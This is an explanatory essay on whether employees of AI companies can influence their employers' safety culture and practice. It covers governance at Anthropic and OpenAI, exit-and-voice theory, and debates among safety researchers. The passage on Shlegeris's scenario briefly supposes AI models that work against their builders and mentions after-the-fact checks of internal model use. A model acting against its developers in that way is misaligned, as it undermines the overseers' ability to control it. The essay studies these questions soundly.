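# Can employees of AI companies shape their employers' culture and safety practice?

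## How an AI company makes safety decisions, and what its staff can do about them

AI companies, also called AI labs, are the firms that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Some of their employees think these models could do great harm, and joined or stay in the hope of making the company more careful. People who share that aim disagree about whether this works. Some think employees can shape a company, some think the company mostly changes its employees, and others think employees can have real influence, but only if they are unusually resilient. Judging between these views requires knowing who makes safety decisions and where an insider (a current employee below the top leadership who wants the company to act more safely) can take part in the process.

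### Who decides

The decisions that matter most for safety are whether to train a model, whether to release it, how much staff and computing power to give safety work, and what to put in the company's written rules. Companies usually publish those rules as a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a detailed example. Its current procedure, in force since July 2026, centres on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months.

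Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. They collect criticism from colleagues, and usually from trusted outsiders too. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and release. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The directors and trustees have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that competitors' models create anyway.

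The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves in consultation with the Trust. The policy is much looser on money and computing power. The officer oversees the "allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy gives no figure. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for safety work. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments and concedes that the work behind them can conflict with commercial priorities. Day to day, research leaders have a large say in which projects get staff and computing power.

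The executives answer to the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, the Trust elects and removes the directors who fill a majority of the authorised seats. The seven co-founders receive 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the filing gives the Trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, so it has to act through the directors it elects. The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

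A vacant seat can cost a board majority its control. Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors had become a majority when Narasimhan joined. But by early October 2026, the forum writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted one of the Trust's four seats as vacant. That left three directors from the Trust and three from the shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

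OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI wrote a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. It lists who may propose changes to it: the advisory group, the executive leadership, and five named heads of functions such as security, legal affairs and "preparedness" (the study of catastrophic risks).

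Leaders can also reorganise the teams that such rules depend on. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups. Such a reorganisation does not prove that less safety work gets done.

In both companies, insiders supply evidence and criticism, while a few executives decide. Anthropic's employees do, however, receive a special class of shares with votes on "certain limited matters". *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), interprets this as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If that is right, the shares give staff influence when they side with the founders, but are of little use to an insider who disagrees with the founders.

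Employees' access to information also matters, because they can only object to risks they know about. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to read the unredacted Risk Reports. The policy now guarantees that access to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because of the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth.

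### Safety practice and safety culture

Safety practice is what a company does about risk: its tests, release decisions, written rules, and the staff and computing power it assigns to the work. Safety culture is the shared habits and expectations that determine whether people speak up about risks and whether anyone listens and acts. A company can have extensive safety rules even if its employees keep their doubts to themselves.

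The risk-management literature has worked on this longer than the AI industry has. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, apply lessons from banking, aviation and nuclear power to AI labs. Senior managers take the major decisions on risk, they argue, but people several levels further down create the risks and are often the ones who notice them. Two ideas describe what has to happen between those levels:

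- A **speak-up culture** is a workplace in which employees feel able to voice opinions and concerns without fearing the consequences. Aviation has a related term, "just culture", for a workplace where nobody suffers retaliation for reporting a problem. Anonymous reporting channels are part of it.
- The **tone at the top** is the way senior leaders express the organisation's values and guide employees by them, including what they communicate about risk and safety.

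Campos and colleagues hold that the tone leaders set ultimately drives every other part of the culture. They also describe how managers at each level have reasons to report success, so each level leaves out some of the bad news, and leaders underestimate the danger even though nobody has lied to them.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 is the standard example of an organisation losing sight of a known risk. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal could fail in the cold. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the accident, which traced how social, political and economic conditions obscured that concern and others. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance", in which people grow used to warning signs that once would have stopped them. Kroll and colleagues see the same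 preconditions across the information technology sector, including permanent rush and cultures of "no bad news". Among other remedies, they suggest that organisations accept and reward "curmudgeons", employees who habitually look for what could go wrong. Because the disasters they study come from spaceflight, aviation, medicine and finance, they are good evidence of how organisations fail but weaker evidence of how any particular AI lab behaves.

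This literature points to both a limit on employees' influence and a source of it. If leaders set the culture, employees can change it only by changing what leaders say and reward, which is hard from below. But leaders also depend on information that only staff can give them. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend that the executive who runs the risk process advise and challenge the decision-makers without being one of them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does not fit that advice well, because the officer both oversees the policy and shares the final decision with the chief executive.

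### Exit, voice and loyalty

The most widely used account of what dissatisfied members of an organisation can do comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which examines how firms, parties and states find out that they are getting worse. Members can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, or stay and complain, which he calls voice. Exit shows leaders that something is wrong, but seldom what. Voice gives them more information, but it takes effort and may achieve nothing.

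Resigning and pushing for change from inside can work against each other. Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railway, which stayed inefficient although lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people most likely to demand improvement. Losing their revenue put little pressure on it, because it could fall back on public money. The same could happen at an AI lab if its most worried employees resign and it has plenty of applicants to replace them.

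Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment to the organisation that makes a member slower to leave, which gives voice time to work. But Hirschman also argued that voice is stronger when a threat of exit backs it, whether stated or implied. The threat is credible only if the employee can afford to leave, and it has force only if the company would miss them. The claim that scarce technical talent gives AI staff unusual power depends on their being hard to replace. High pay and shares that reward long service make leaving harder to afford. On this account, the best-placed critic is someone who cares enough about the company to try to repair it but could still leave.

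Hirschman noted that someone who leaves an organisation producing a public good or a public harm still has to live with the result, whereas a customer who stops buying poor goods is usually rid of the problem. An employee who fears a catastrophe from AI would still be in danger after resigning, which gives them a reason to stay and argue, or to leave and go on arguing in public.

### What staff can do

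Employees can shape safety practice most directly by doing safety work. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists technical safety research, governance research, policy design and information security as roles aimed at reducing risk. Employees in these roles have stronger models, more computing power and closer contact with decision-makers than outsiders do. The guide warns that the great majority of jobs at these companies mainly speed up AI development, and that even alignment research (work on making models do what people intend) can have that effect by making models more useful.

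Employees can also draft their company's safety framework. They rarely approve it, but whoever drafts it chooses its thresholds and definitions, and these can influence other companies' frameworks. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's 2023 policy seems to have influenced the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within the following year.

Employees don't need a special post to persuade their colleagues. 80,000 Hours says an employee can become part of the organisation's "conscience", especially in a smaller company, by taking concerns seriously and discussing them. A petition shows leaders how many employees share a concern. Refusing a task goes further because it delays the company's work, but a manager can often reassign it and may hold the refusal against the employee.

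Formal reporting channels give staff an option between persuasion and open conflict. Anthropic describes an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its scaling policy. Under that policy, the company must investigate reports of breaches promptly, update the board on them every quarter, and protect the people who make them. Staff can report to someone who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. These protections are real, but they cover only reports of breaches. An employee who thinks the company is following its policy, but that the policy is too weak, has no breach to report and must use the forum or argue for a stronger policy.

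Employees can also resign, either quietly or with a public explanation, and can take information to journalists, lawmakers or regulators, with legal protection that varies by case. A non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a person to criticise the company, can prevent much of this. Anthropic has committed not to use such agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

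80,000 Hours thinks that complaints, whistleblowing and resignations will in many cases make no difference or could backfire, and that hoping to influence a company's culture should not be a big reason for taking a job there. This is an informed opinion, based partly on surveys of people the organisation considers experts. It last revised the guide substantially in August 2024, before the events of 2025 and 2026.

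### What would count as influence

Claims of influence often group together results of very different value. An insider may secure a single decision, a written rule, a share of resources or a lasting norm. The same three tests apply to each result, but the evidence needed differs.

| Result | Would it have happened anyway? | Did the company carry it out? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single decision, such as a delayed release | Did leaders, customers or regulators already want it? | Did the release wait, and did the extra tests take place? | Did the next comparable model get the same care? |
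| A written rule | Did a law or a competitor's example already push towards it? | Do records or outside reviews show compliance? | Is the rule still in force and as strict? |
| A share of resources | Would the team have grown with the company? | Did the people and computing power arrive? | Did the share hold as the company grew? |
| A lasting norm | Did the founders bring it with them? | Do staff pass on bad news, and do managers act on it? | Did it outlive the people who started it? |

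The hardest question is what would have happened anyway, because companies act for several reasons at once. Insiders at OpenAI may have wanted a document like the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, but it would probably exist even if they hadn't, since OpenAI presents it as a way of meeting its legal obligations.

It is easier to check whether a company carries out its promises, at least where it keeps records. In the log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists shortfalls from the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. An outsider could see the change as a sensible correction or as the company loosening a rule to fit its practice, and can't tell which from the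 log alone.

A safety commitment that looks like a permanent gain can later be replaced. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with plans for the company and recommendations for the whole industry that it says it cannot follow alone.

A fair meaning of "reliably" is that ordinary insiders, as well as star researchers and friends of the founders, get results that pass the three tests in a substantial share of their serious attempts. This should hold at more than one company and include cases where the safer course costs money or takes longer, because most leaders will accept a precaution that requires neither money nor extra time. Staff need not win every time, since no group in a company does, but one famous victory is not enough.

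Even with this definition, a count of successes is an unreliable measure of staff influence. Failed attempts tend to stay private, which makes staff look more powerful than they are, but quiet persuasion leaves few traces, so a count also misses some of their influence. The evidence therefore has to come largely from individual cases. The most informative are those in which the leadership first wanted something else, outside pressure was slight, and the record shows what the company did afterwards.

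## The view that employees can shape a company from inside

People who hold this view think AI companies depend so heavily on their staff, and work in such a hurry, that concerned employees can make them noticeably more careful. They differ about where this influence comes from. The investor Roy Bahat attributes it to bargaining power, while 80,000 Hours and safety researchers inside the companies put more weight on persuasion, trust and useful work that nobody else gets round to.

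### Bargaining power

Bahat heads the venture-capital firm Bloomberg Beta and has invested in AI for more than a decade. His case, published by Brookings as *Researchers United?* at the start of 2025, begins with the scarcity of skilled labour. Most technology companies can choose among thousands of people for most roles, but an accomplished AI technologist once told Bahat that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. Bahat accepts that the number has grown, but he thinks very few people can improve the best models, where he sees most of the value. The work resembles science more than ordinary software engineering and may call for doctoral-level training, so companies can't quickly replace the people who do it. Standout researchers were earning $5 million or more a year when he wrote.

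Bahat concludes that losing staff is "potentially fatal" for an AI lab, which gives its leaders a strong reason to listen to employees. As evidence, he lists things lab employees have done that other Silicon Valley employees rarely do: resisting military contracts, asking the US securities regulator to investigate their own employer, and pressing executives to create oversight bodies. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, staff threatened to leave together and got him back.

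This kind of power makes a company safer only if the employees who hold it want safety. Bahat thinks they often do, or at least want it more than their leaders do. Employees hear more criticism of the company, lose less pride by changing their minds, and have less reason to maximise the share price whatever the consequences. Bahat calls them society's "first line of defense and its last" because they may notice flaws before executives do, know which remedies would backfire, and can act faster than a legislature.

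The claim that talent is scarce has some independent support. 80,000 Hours takes the companies' high salaries and fast hiring as signs that talent is a substantial bottleneck. It also argues that one person's choice whether to take a job makes a difference even if somebody else would fill it, because the company's first choice will probably do the work better than its second.

The claim about what employees want is weaker. OpenAI's staff showed their power most clearly when they forced the return of a chief executive whom the board had removed for alleged dishonesty. Whether or not the board was right to remove him, the staff overrode the body that was supposed to hold the company to its mission. Bahat says only that employees "may care more" about the risks, and he concedes that the difference between worker and owner at an AI lab is a matter of degree. An employee with valuable shares has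 some of the same incentives as the boss.

Bargaining power is also uneven. Losing a researcher who can train a better model hurts a company, but the people most worried about AI may do work that a careless company could easily do without. Bahat acknowledges that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that leaders control the budgets, which can run to billions of dollars for one model. Some people have resigned because they had too little influence, and he expects others to take their place, "often with similar ideas". If he is right, a resignation hurts the company less than his argument requires, though people with similar concerns would still work there.

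Bahat proposes that employees organise. They could ask for a representative on the board, or for a works council, a formal body through which staff advise executives. He disputes that this would slow a company down. Bahat may be biased, because he invests in AI and gains from the industry's success. The idea that employees can protect the public sooner than governments can also suits companies that want light regulation. However, few investors campaign for works councils as he does. Employees at several labs confirmed the thrust of his argument when he tried it out on them, but this is weak evidence because people seldom object to hearing that they are powerful.

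### Becoming the company's conscience

Someone with no special bargaining power can still affect what colleagues take seriously. 80,000 Hours' advice on becoming part of a company's "conscience" is largely about getting colleagues to listen. It says employees should spend almost all their working time doing their jobs well, because criticism is "usually far more powerful coming from a high performer". They should save their objections for the most important issues, since some objections will harm their prospects in the company. They also need to know the subject and be able to discuss it with people from other intellectual backgrounds. An employee who argues badly can leave colleagues thinking that the case for caution is weak.

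Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, gave a likely reason why employees can shape a small company more easily in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. In a start-up, everyone can know everyone else and follow what is happening. Once an organisation has more than about 1,000 people, it has to delegate decisions to many managers, who each protect something different, and disagreements go up the hierarchy until someone senior enough settles them. Persuading immediate colleagues then changes much less. The leading labs have grown a great deal, so the best time for employees to act as a company's conscience may already have passed.

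An employee outside the safety teams usually gains influence by doing the job well, which also helps speed up the AI development that worries them. This is a good reason to treat influence over culture as a bonus in a job worth taking on other grounds, as 80,000 Hours does.

### Ten concerned people in a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, asks what staff could achieve with hardly any leverage. He imagines an AI company in a great rush. It claims to care about risk but doesn't take seriously the possibility that its models might work against the people who built them, though ten of its employees do. Participants in the online debate that followed assumed the company had about 1,000 researchers.

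Shlegeris assumes that the company is a "do-ocracy", as many start-ups are, where people who take on a piece of work largely decide how to do it. This gives the ten employees some freedom, but they have little political capital and keep their jobs only as long as firing them is more trouble than leaving them alone.

Their changes must therefore use little computing power, because they have little, and require almost nothing from anyone else. If a safety measure makes a colleague's work harder, the company will reverse it. The ten can make their own work as complicated as they like, provided they don't complicate anyone else's. Even so, Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the danger from such a company. Far more worried people would be outside the company than inside it, and they could design research for the ten to adopt on a small budget.

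Outside research reaches companies through sympathetic insiders. Rohin Shah heads the team at Google DeepMind that works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work). In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025, Shah said Redwood's research was probably the outside work most useful to his company.

Shah was also the most prominent critic of the scenario. One dispute was about how much computing power the ten would get. A share in proportion to their numbers would be 1%. Shlegeris suggested 3%, after another participant argued that the ten could get more than that because some of what they wanted would look reasonable to almost anyone in the company. Shah also started at 1% but went down to about 0.3%, reasoning that the ten wouldn't need much computing power and that the company would presumably value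 their work less than that of its other researchers.

Another participant thought that 3% was far too generous, and wrote that it was probably more than the computing power OpenAI had promised to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, and had then taken back. OpenAI's withdrawal of resources it had publicly promised is a fair warning about a company that had promised none. But the exact share is not decisive, because Shah thinks the ten could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

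The more serious dispute was about the burden on colleagues. In *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, Shah objected that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without affecting anyone else's work. He thought Shlegeris underestimated how complicated these companies' systems are and how many constraints their builders work under. Even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting somebody. One participant who agreed with Shah added that hurried engineers move on as soon as something works, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

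Shlegeris replied that Shah was generalising from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. He added that the ten would deal mostly with models used by the company's own staff, and much less with customer products. In an addition to his comment, Shah allowed for one exception. He wrote that the ten might check internal use of the models after the fact, which would trouble some colleagues but probably not many, especially if the same checks gave the company information it wanted. The two positions are therefore closer than "approximately zero" suggests. Both men think some useful changes are possible, though Shah thinks the ten would usually have to offer something in return.

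Other participants raised obstacles that have little to do with computing power. The company might keep its teams apart, so that the ten never learned what the riskiest projects were doing. Shah replied that information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people unless somebody works to improve it. Managers might decide that people who worry about AI cause trouble, and stop hiring them. As models take over more of the research, a company might need only a small trusted group for its most important project and keep everyone else out. That would also weaken Bahat's argument, which depends on companies needing many scarce people.

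Shah also doubted that ten random safety researchers would accomplish much. Shlegeris agreed that at least some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which he called atypical among people in AI safety. This brings him somewhat closer to the view that only exceptional people can have influence.

Changes that suit everybody are the easiest for the ten to win, but the company already half wants them and might have adopted some without any help. A comment in *bronson schoen's shortform*, a later forum thread, recommends that the ten prioritize things that the teams building more powerful models wouldn't otherwise do. However, the ten will find the fewest allies for those changes.

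### Accounts from Google DeepMind

Nanda used to reason that if a safety measure would make money, somebody at the company was probably already working on it, and that if it wouldn't, nobody would allow it, so a safety team would have little to add. He now considers this "incredibly wrong", because companies "are not efficient markets internally". Hardly anyone has the job of searching the whole organisation for missed opportunities, least of all in safety, and people in machine learning tend to fix current problems before preparing for future ones. Many improvements that nobody would oppose happen very late, or never, unless a safety team carries them through. When a problem does eventually force the company to act, Nanda expects a rushed and shallow fix if nobody has prepared a better one.

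In his method, a safety team finds colleagues who want the same tool for some other reason, and together they get it adopted. Once the tool is in use, adding a safety feature to it is much easier than introducing a new tool. Handing over finished code also helps, because a busy team will accept it more readily than promise its own engineers' time. The people who decide will want to know whether the change solves a problem they care about, what else it might damage, what it costs to run and how hard it is to install.

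For larger decisions, Nanda recommends becoming a neutral technical adviser whom senior people trust. Such an adviser has to say when a fear is exaggerated, or nobody will listen when one is justified. Nanda says that Shah, his manager, is very influential at Google DeepMind largely because of this approach. A commenter in *ryan greenblatt's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, doubts that ordinary Anthropic employees can sway high-stakes decisions by pressuring the leadership, but thinks that empirical evidence could change the leaders' minds.

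Written rules can create pressure that no individual employee could. Nanda likes safety frameworks because they produce "managed crises". He says that when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning level for helping with cyberattacks, there was suddenly a lot of energy for developing safeguards, because the company had already committed to having them in place by the next threshold. Employees who get a threshold into the rules while it seems remote can therefore gain support later without winning the whole argument again.

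Wiblin, who also conducted this interview, raised a doubt he had heard from Beth Barnes, the head of METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. Barnes had seen many technical people join AI companies hoping to steer their decisions, but doing so takes a talent for building consensus and a great deal of time, and researchers spend most of their time on research. Nanda saw some truth in this, but answered that most people who improve safety at Google DeepMind never try to steer the company's decisions. A few senior people deal with the rest of the company, and everyone else helps them by showing that a technique works, making it cheaper or writing the code. On his account, an ordinary engineer can matter, but only in a company that has someone like Shah to make the case.

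Shah told Wiblin that people who worry about AI should treat the companies as "apathetic" rather than as adversaries. He believes Google DeepMind does care, and points out that it has long paid for a safety team it didn't need to have. But a new Gemini model has to meet perhaps 100 requirements at once, and a change that helps meet one can unexpectedly interfere with another, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah says his team knows what it wants to do and now mostly needs people who will get obvious improvements adopted. He still considers company safety teams "probably the biggest force" in making AI systems technically safer.

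Both men know their company far better than any outsider does, but they are describing their own work and their own employer, and both used their interviews to encourage applicants. The successes they describe are mainly improvements that the company was willing to accept once somebody had done the work. They are good evidence that staff can speed up safety work and improve its quality, but much weaker evidence about what happens when safety would mean giving up a product or falling behind a competitor.

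### Joining with doubts

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains why a person with severe doubts about AI companies might still join one. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, where he wrote about catastrophic risks from AI. He left to help design the "constitution" that describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, which Forethought's short profile, *Joe Carlsmith*, lists as his current work. This puts him in a good position to influence the company from inside, because he can shape something it uses without first having to talk its leaders out of a plan.

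Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He thinks neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safely, and that a wiser world would not let any company try. But companies are allowed to try, and he argues that the leading ones are unusually well placed to do useful things such as setting good standards for testing, publishing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things and that it does more good than harm, though he is less sure of the latter than he would like. He also thinks someone can do good work inside an organisation that does harm overall, so the question does not have to be settled before deciding to work there.

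He distrusts any account of Anthropic's value that relies on the company taking such steps when they would badly damage its business. An insider who shares that distrust will look for influence mainly where safety measures require fairly little sacrifice from the company, as Shlegeris's ten insiders have to.

Carlsmith also protected his ability to speak and to leave. He agreed with Anthropic in advance that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. He can write freely on other subjects, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. If he finds that he can't do the public writing he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave, and he plans to keep his finances in a state that would let him. Even so, he recognises that his colleagues and his shares in the company could distort his judgement.

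One reader replied that the essay fully justifies not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith could achieve more by campaigning for an international treaty to restrain all the companies. Carlsmith thinks restraint matters a great deal, but that somebody also has to learn how to make the systems safe, and that a company's own evidence and support can help bring restraint about. Who is right depends on what Anthropic does when restraint becomes expensive, which neither of them can settle by argument. Carlsmith wrote the essay before his first day at the company, so it records his considered expectations rather than results.

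The choice of company also matters, because an extra insider may add most where insiders find it hardest to get anything done. Carlsmith takes seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the available safety talent, and accepts that he is adding to the problem. In the debate on Shlegeris's scenario, a participant who advises safety staff on such decisions said they should usually stay at a company that has very few people like them, but that one more person adds much less at Anthropic. Nanda wants every leading lab to have an excellent safety team, but thinks only certain kinds of people will have much effect at companies less interested in safety.

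### What the view predicts about past cases

If Bahat is right, employees should have the most influence when the company would struggle to replace them and believes they might leave. They should sometimes win against the leadership's wishes, even when the result seriously harms the company, and win less often as hiring gets easier. His argument would be much weaker if highly valued researchers had repeatedly objected and resigned while their companies carried on as before. Cases in which staff used their power to protect the company's growth or their own shares would confirm that they have power, but not that it makes AI safer.

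If Nanda's and Shah's accounts are right, most successes should be tests, safeguards and written thresholds that leaders were willing to accept, and very few should be cancelled products or long delays. Successes should also come mainly through a few trusted senior people, so a safety team that lost them would get its proposals adopted more slowly even if its budget stayed the same. In Shlegeris's scenario, careless companies would keep a few low-effort safeguards until these started to slow other people down.

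Quiet successes of this kind are hard to attribute to employees, but their timing can provide some evidence. Nanda claims that companies leave useful safety work undone until somebody inside takes it up. A case would support this claim if insiders had a safeguard ready well before an incident, a law or a large customer made it necessary, while a competitor with few staff concerned about safety had nothing prepared.

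## The view that the company changes its employees

On the opposing view, an AI company influences its concerned employees far more than they influence it. The company may change their minds, but it can also get the same result by hiring, promoting and keeping people who already suit it. This can happen without anyone at the company being greedy or dishonest.

### Four requirements for steering a company

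Joe Rogero, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, advises against working at a leading lab whenever an engineer asks. Rogero credits the labs with some landmark safety research but doubts that anyone joining now could slow the development of superhuman AI from inside. A new employee would have to gain influence in an organisation already committed to building more powerful models, avoid adopting its outlook, push the whole organisation to act against its economic incentives, and survive the backlash long enough to make a difference.

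These requirements interfere with each other. Companies mostly promote people who help them succeed, so the years someone spends earning a senior post also expose them to the company's outlook. Anyone who keeps an independent outlook and argues against the company's plans uses up the goodwill that the post depends on. Rogero says the safety-minded people still at the labs have limited professional capital, which they must manage carefully to keep their positions. As a hypothetical example, a person with a 50% chance of meeting each of the four requirements would have a 1 in 16 chance of meeting them all if the chances were independent. The true odds would be worse if meeting one requirement makes another harder.

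Rogero offers no figures. His main evidence is that many of OpenAI's safety-focused staff have left, and he concludes that "this game was already played, and the incentives won". He also sets a high standard for what counts as employee influence. Roy Bahat hopes organised employees could push a company against its interests, but Neel Nanda and Buck Shlegeris expect most insiders to win only changes that require little sacrifice from the company, and these provoke little backlash. Rogero's answer is that most safety work at the labs enables or excuses building more powerful models without solving the hard problems.

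### When the companies were small

Holly Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, argues that one more concerned person can no longer influence an AI company of 1,000 people with duties to its investors, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way". Elmore now campaigns for a pause in AI development, but in 2016 she thought it was worth placing safety-minded people at OpenAI. In her view, the companies were then small enough for a few recruits to have some chance of setting their standards and culture. She thinks this changed around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. By then the companies had a successful method and an extremely valuable product, and they were racing each other.

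Others have described a similar change. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalls being "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure and says this has probably changed. In *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert attributes the change to the cost of training models. He argues that a lab that needs about $100 billion has to look normal to traditional investors or belong to a company that already has the money. Either way, he expects its safety practice to become more like that of any large technology firm, even if its staff's beliefs stay the same. But he concludes that staying is a more direct way to make the leading models safer than founding another company, provided people can accept that they matter less than they used to.

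Employees have achieved some things since ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until he resigned in 2026. In his farewell letter, reported by Gizmodo, he listed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism among his successes and said they had gone into production. This is compatible with Elmore's claim that concerned employees lost the power to win safety measures that went against the company's own mission, since a company may well want defences against bioterrorism for its own reasons.

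Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, thinks even the safety teams do harm. Managers can order safety researchers to do work they never signed up for, and the researchers must comply or lose their jobs. Working long hours with people on similar pay makes it harder to judge clearly. Like 80,000 Hours, Ellen warns that safety research can make products more useful. Having a safety team also makes a company look serious about safety, which helps it recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers, whatever the team's members privately think.

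Ellen's evidence about life inside the companies is thin. It includes a third-hand rumour, which Ellen could not confirm, that Google managers were making safety researchers spend some of their time on Gemini, and Ellen's impression that one researcher was too busy to read an outline Ellen had written. The point about managers' authority doesn't depend on this evidence, because it follows from an ordinary employment contract.

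### Who joins and who leaves

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described how an organisation can become more uniform without changing anyone's mind. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them (attraction), organisations hire applicants who seem to fit (selection), and people who don't fit tend to leave (attrition). Over time the staff become more alike, and their shared outlook becomes the culture. If this happens at an AI lab, most of its employees may sincerely think its risks are acceptable because people who thought otherwise never joined or have left.

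In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Vojtěch Kovařík shows how hiring alone could produce such a staff. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and people's estimates of that chance vary at random. If the company hires only people who think the chance is low enough to accept, its employees will sincerely but mistakenly support the project. The company might also favour people who are too shy to object. A vague hiring standard such as "culture fit" could have the same effect without recruiters intending it.

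An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao replied to Kovařík that selective hiring is "very real" but mainly the applicants' choice, because many people who fear extinction from AI refuse to join OpenAI. Leogao says that those who join and care a lot often become very stressed, and leave largely for that reason. Leogao guesses that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff don't regard extinction as a serious risk, and that most don't really take the prospect of artificial general intelligence seriously either.

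Some departures fit this pattern. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16 as people were "individually giving up". He thought the company was increasingly marginalising safety staff; OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former researcher, has said there was pressure to sign the 2023 staff letter demanding the board's resignation. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI #8* that many of those who didn't sign had left within months, and takes this as a sign that, at best, people who disagreed with the company's direction felt unwelcome or thought their work was harmful.

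Advice to stay away adds to the effect. If the people most worried about AI take Rogero's or Elmore's advice, the companies will employ fewer of them and have a more uniform staff. Elmore accepts this because she thinks concerned employees achieve almost nothing. Someone who thinks they achieve a little has a reason to reject the advice.

### Growth

Rapid hiring can dilute a culture even when nobody leaves. Leogao says OpenAI has roughly doubled in size every year of leogao's time there. In a company that doubles every year, at any time at least half the staff have been there for less than a year. Suppose 100 of a company's 500 employees (20%) are seriously worried about AI. If the company doubles and only 5% of the newcomers share the worry, the proportion falls to 12.5%. After another year like that, it is below 9%.

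Leogao thinks any company of more than ten people needs constant effort to maintain its culture, and that recruiting becomes much harder if the company insists on shared beliefs. OpenAI's culture has therefore splintered, with groups of former Google and Amazon employees keeping their old habits. This makes it harder for an insider to spread a norm. But it also counts against the idea that a company makes its employees alike, since leogao finds that leaders struggle to make staff believe anything in particular.

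### Drift

Drift is a change in a person's views caused by colleagues, pay or status rather than by better arguments. The fullest first-hand account is *What just happened?* (2026) by Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021. Ngo says money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Once there, he found himself "flinching away" from criticism of powerful people.

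Ngo's main example is an argument by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that building advanced AI sooner would be safer. If companies made slow progress while computing hardware piled up, a later breakthrough could use all of that hardware at once and cause a sudden jump in ability. Ngo took this argument at face value until he learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the hardware. He concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives, and was shocked that he had been unable even to consider so large a contradiction. Ngo also found that he had once downvoted a forum post critical of the AI companies, probably because he feared that the safety community would alienate OpenAI. He is now horrified by "how sycophantic my past self was".

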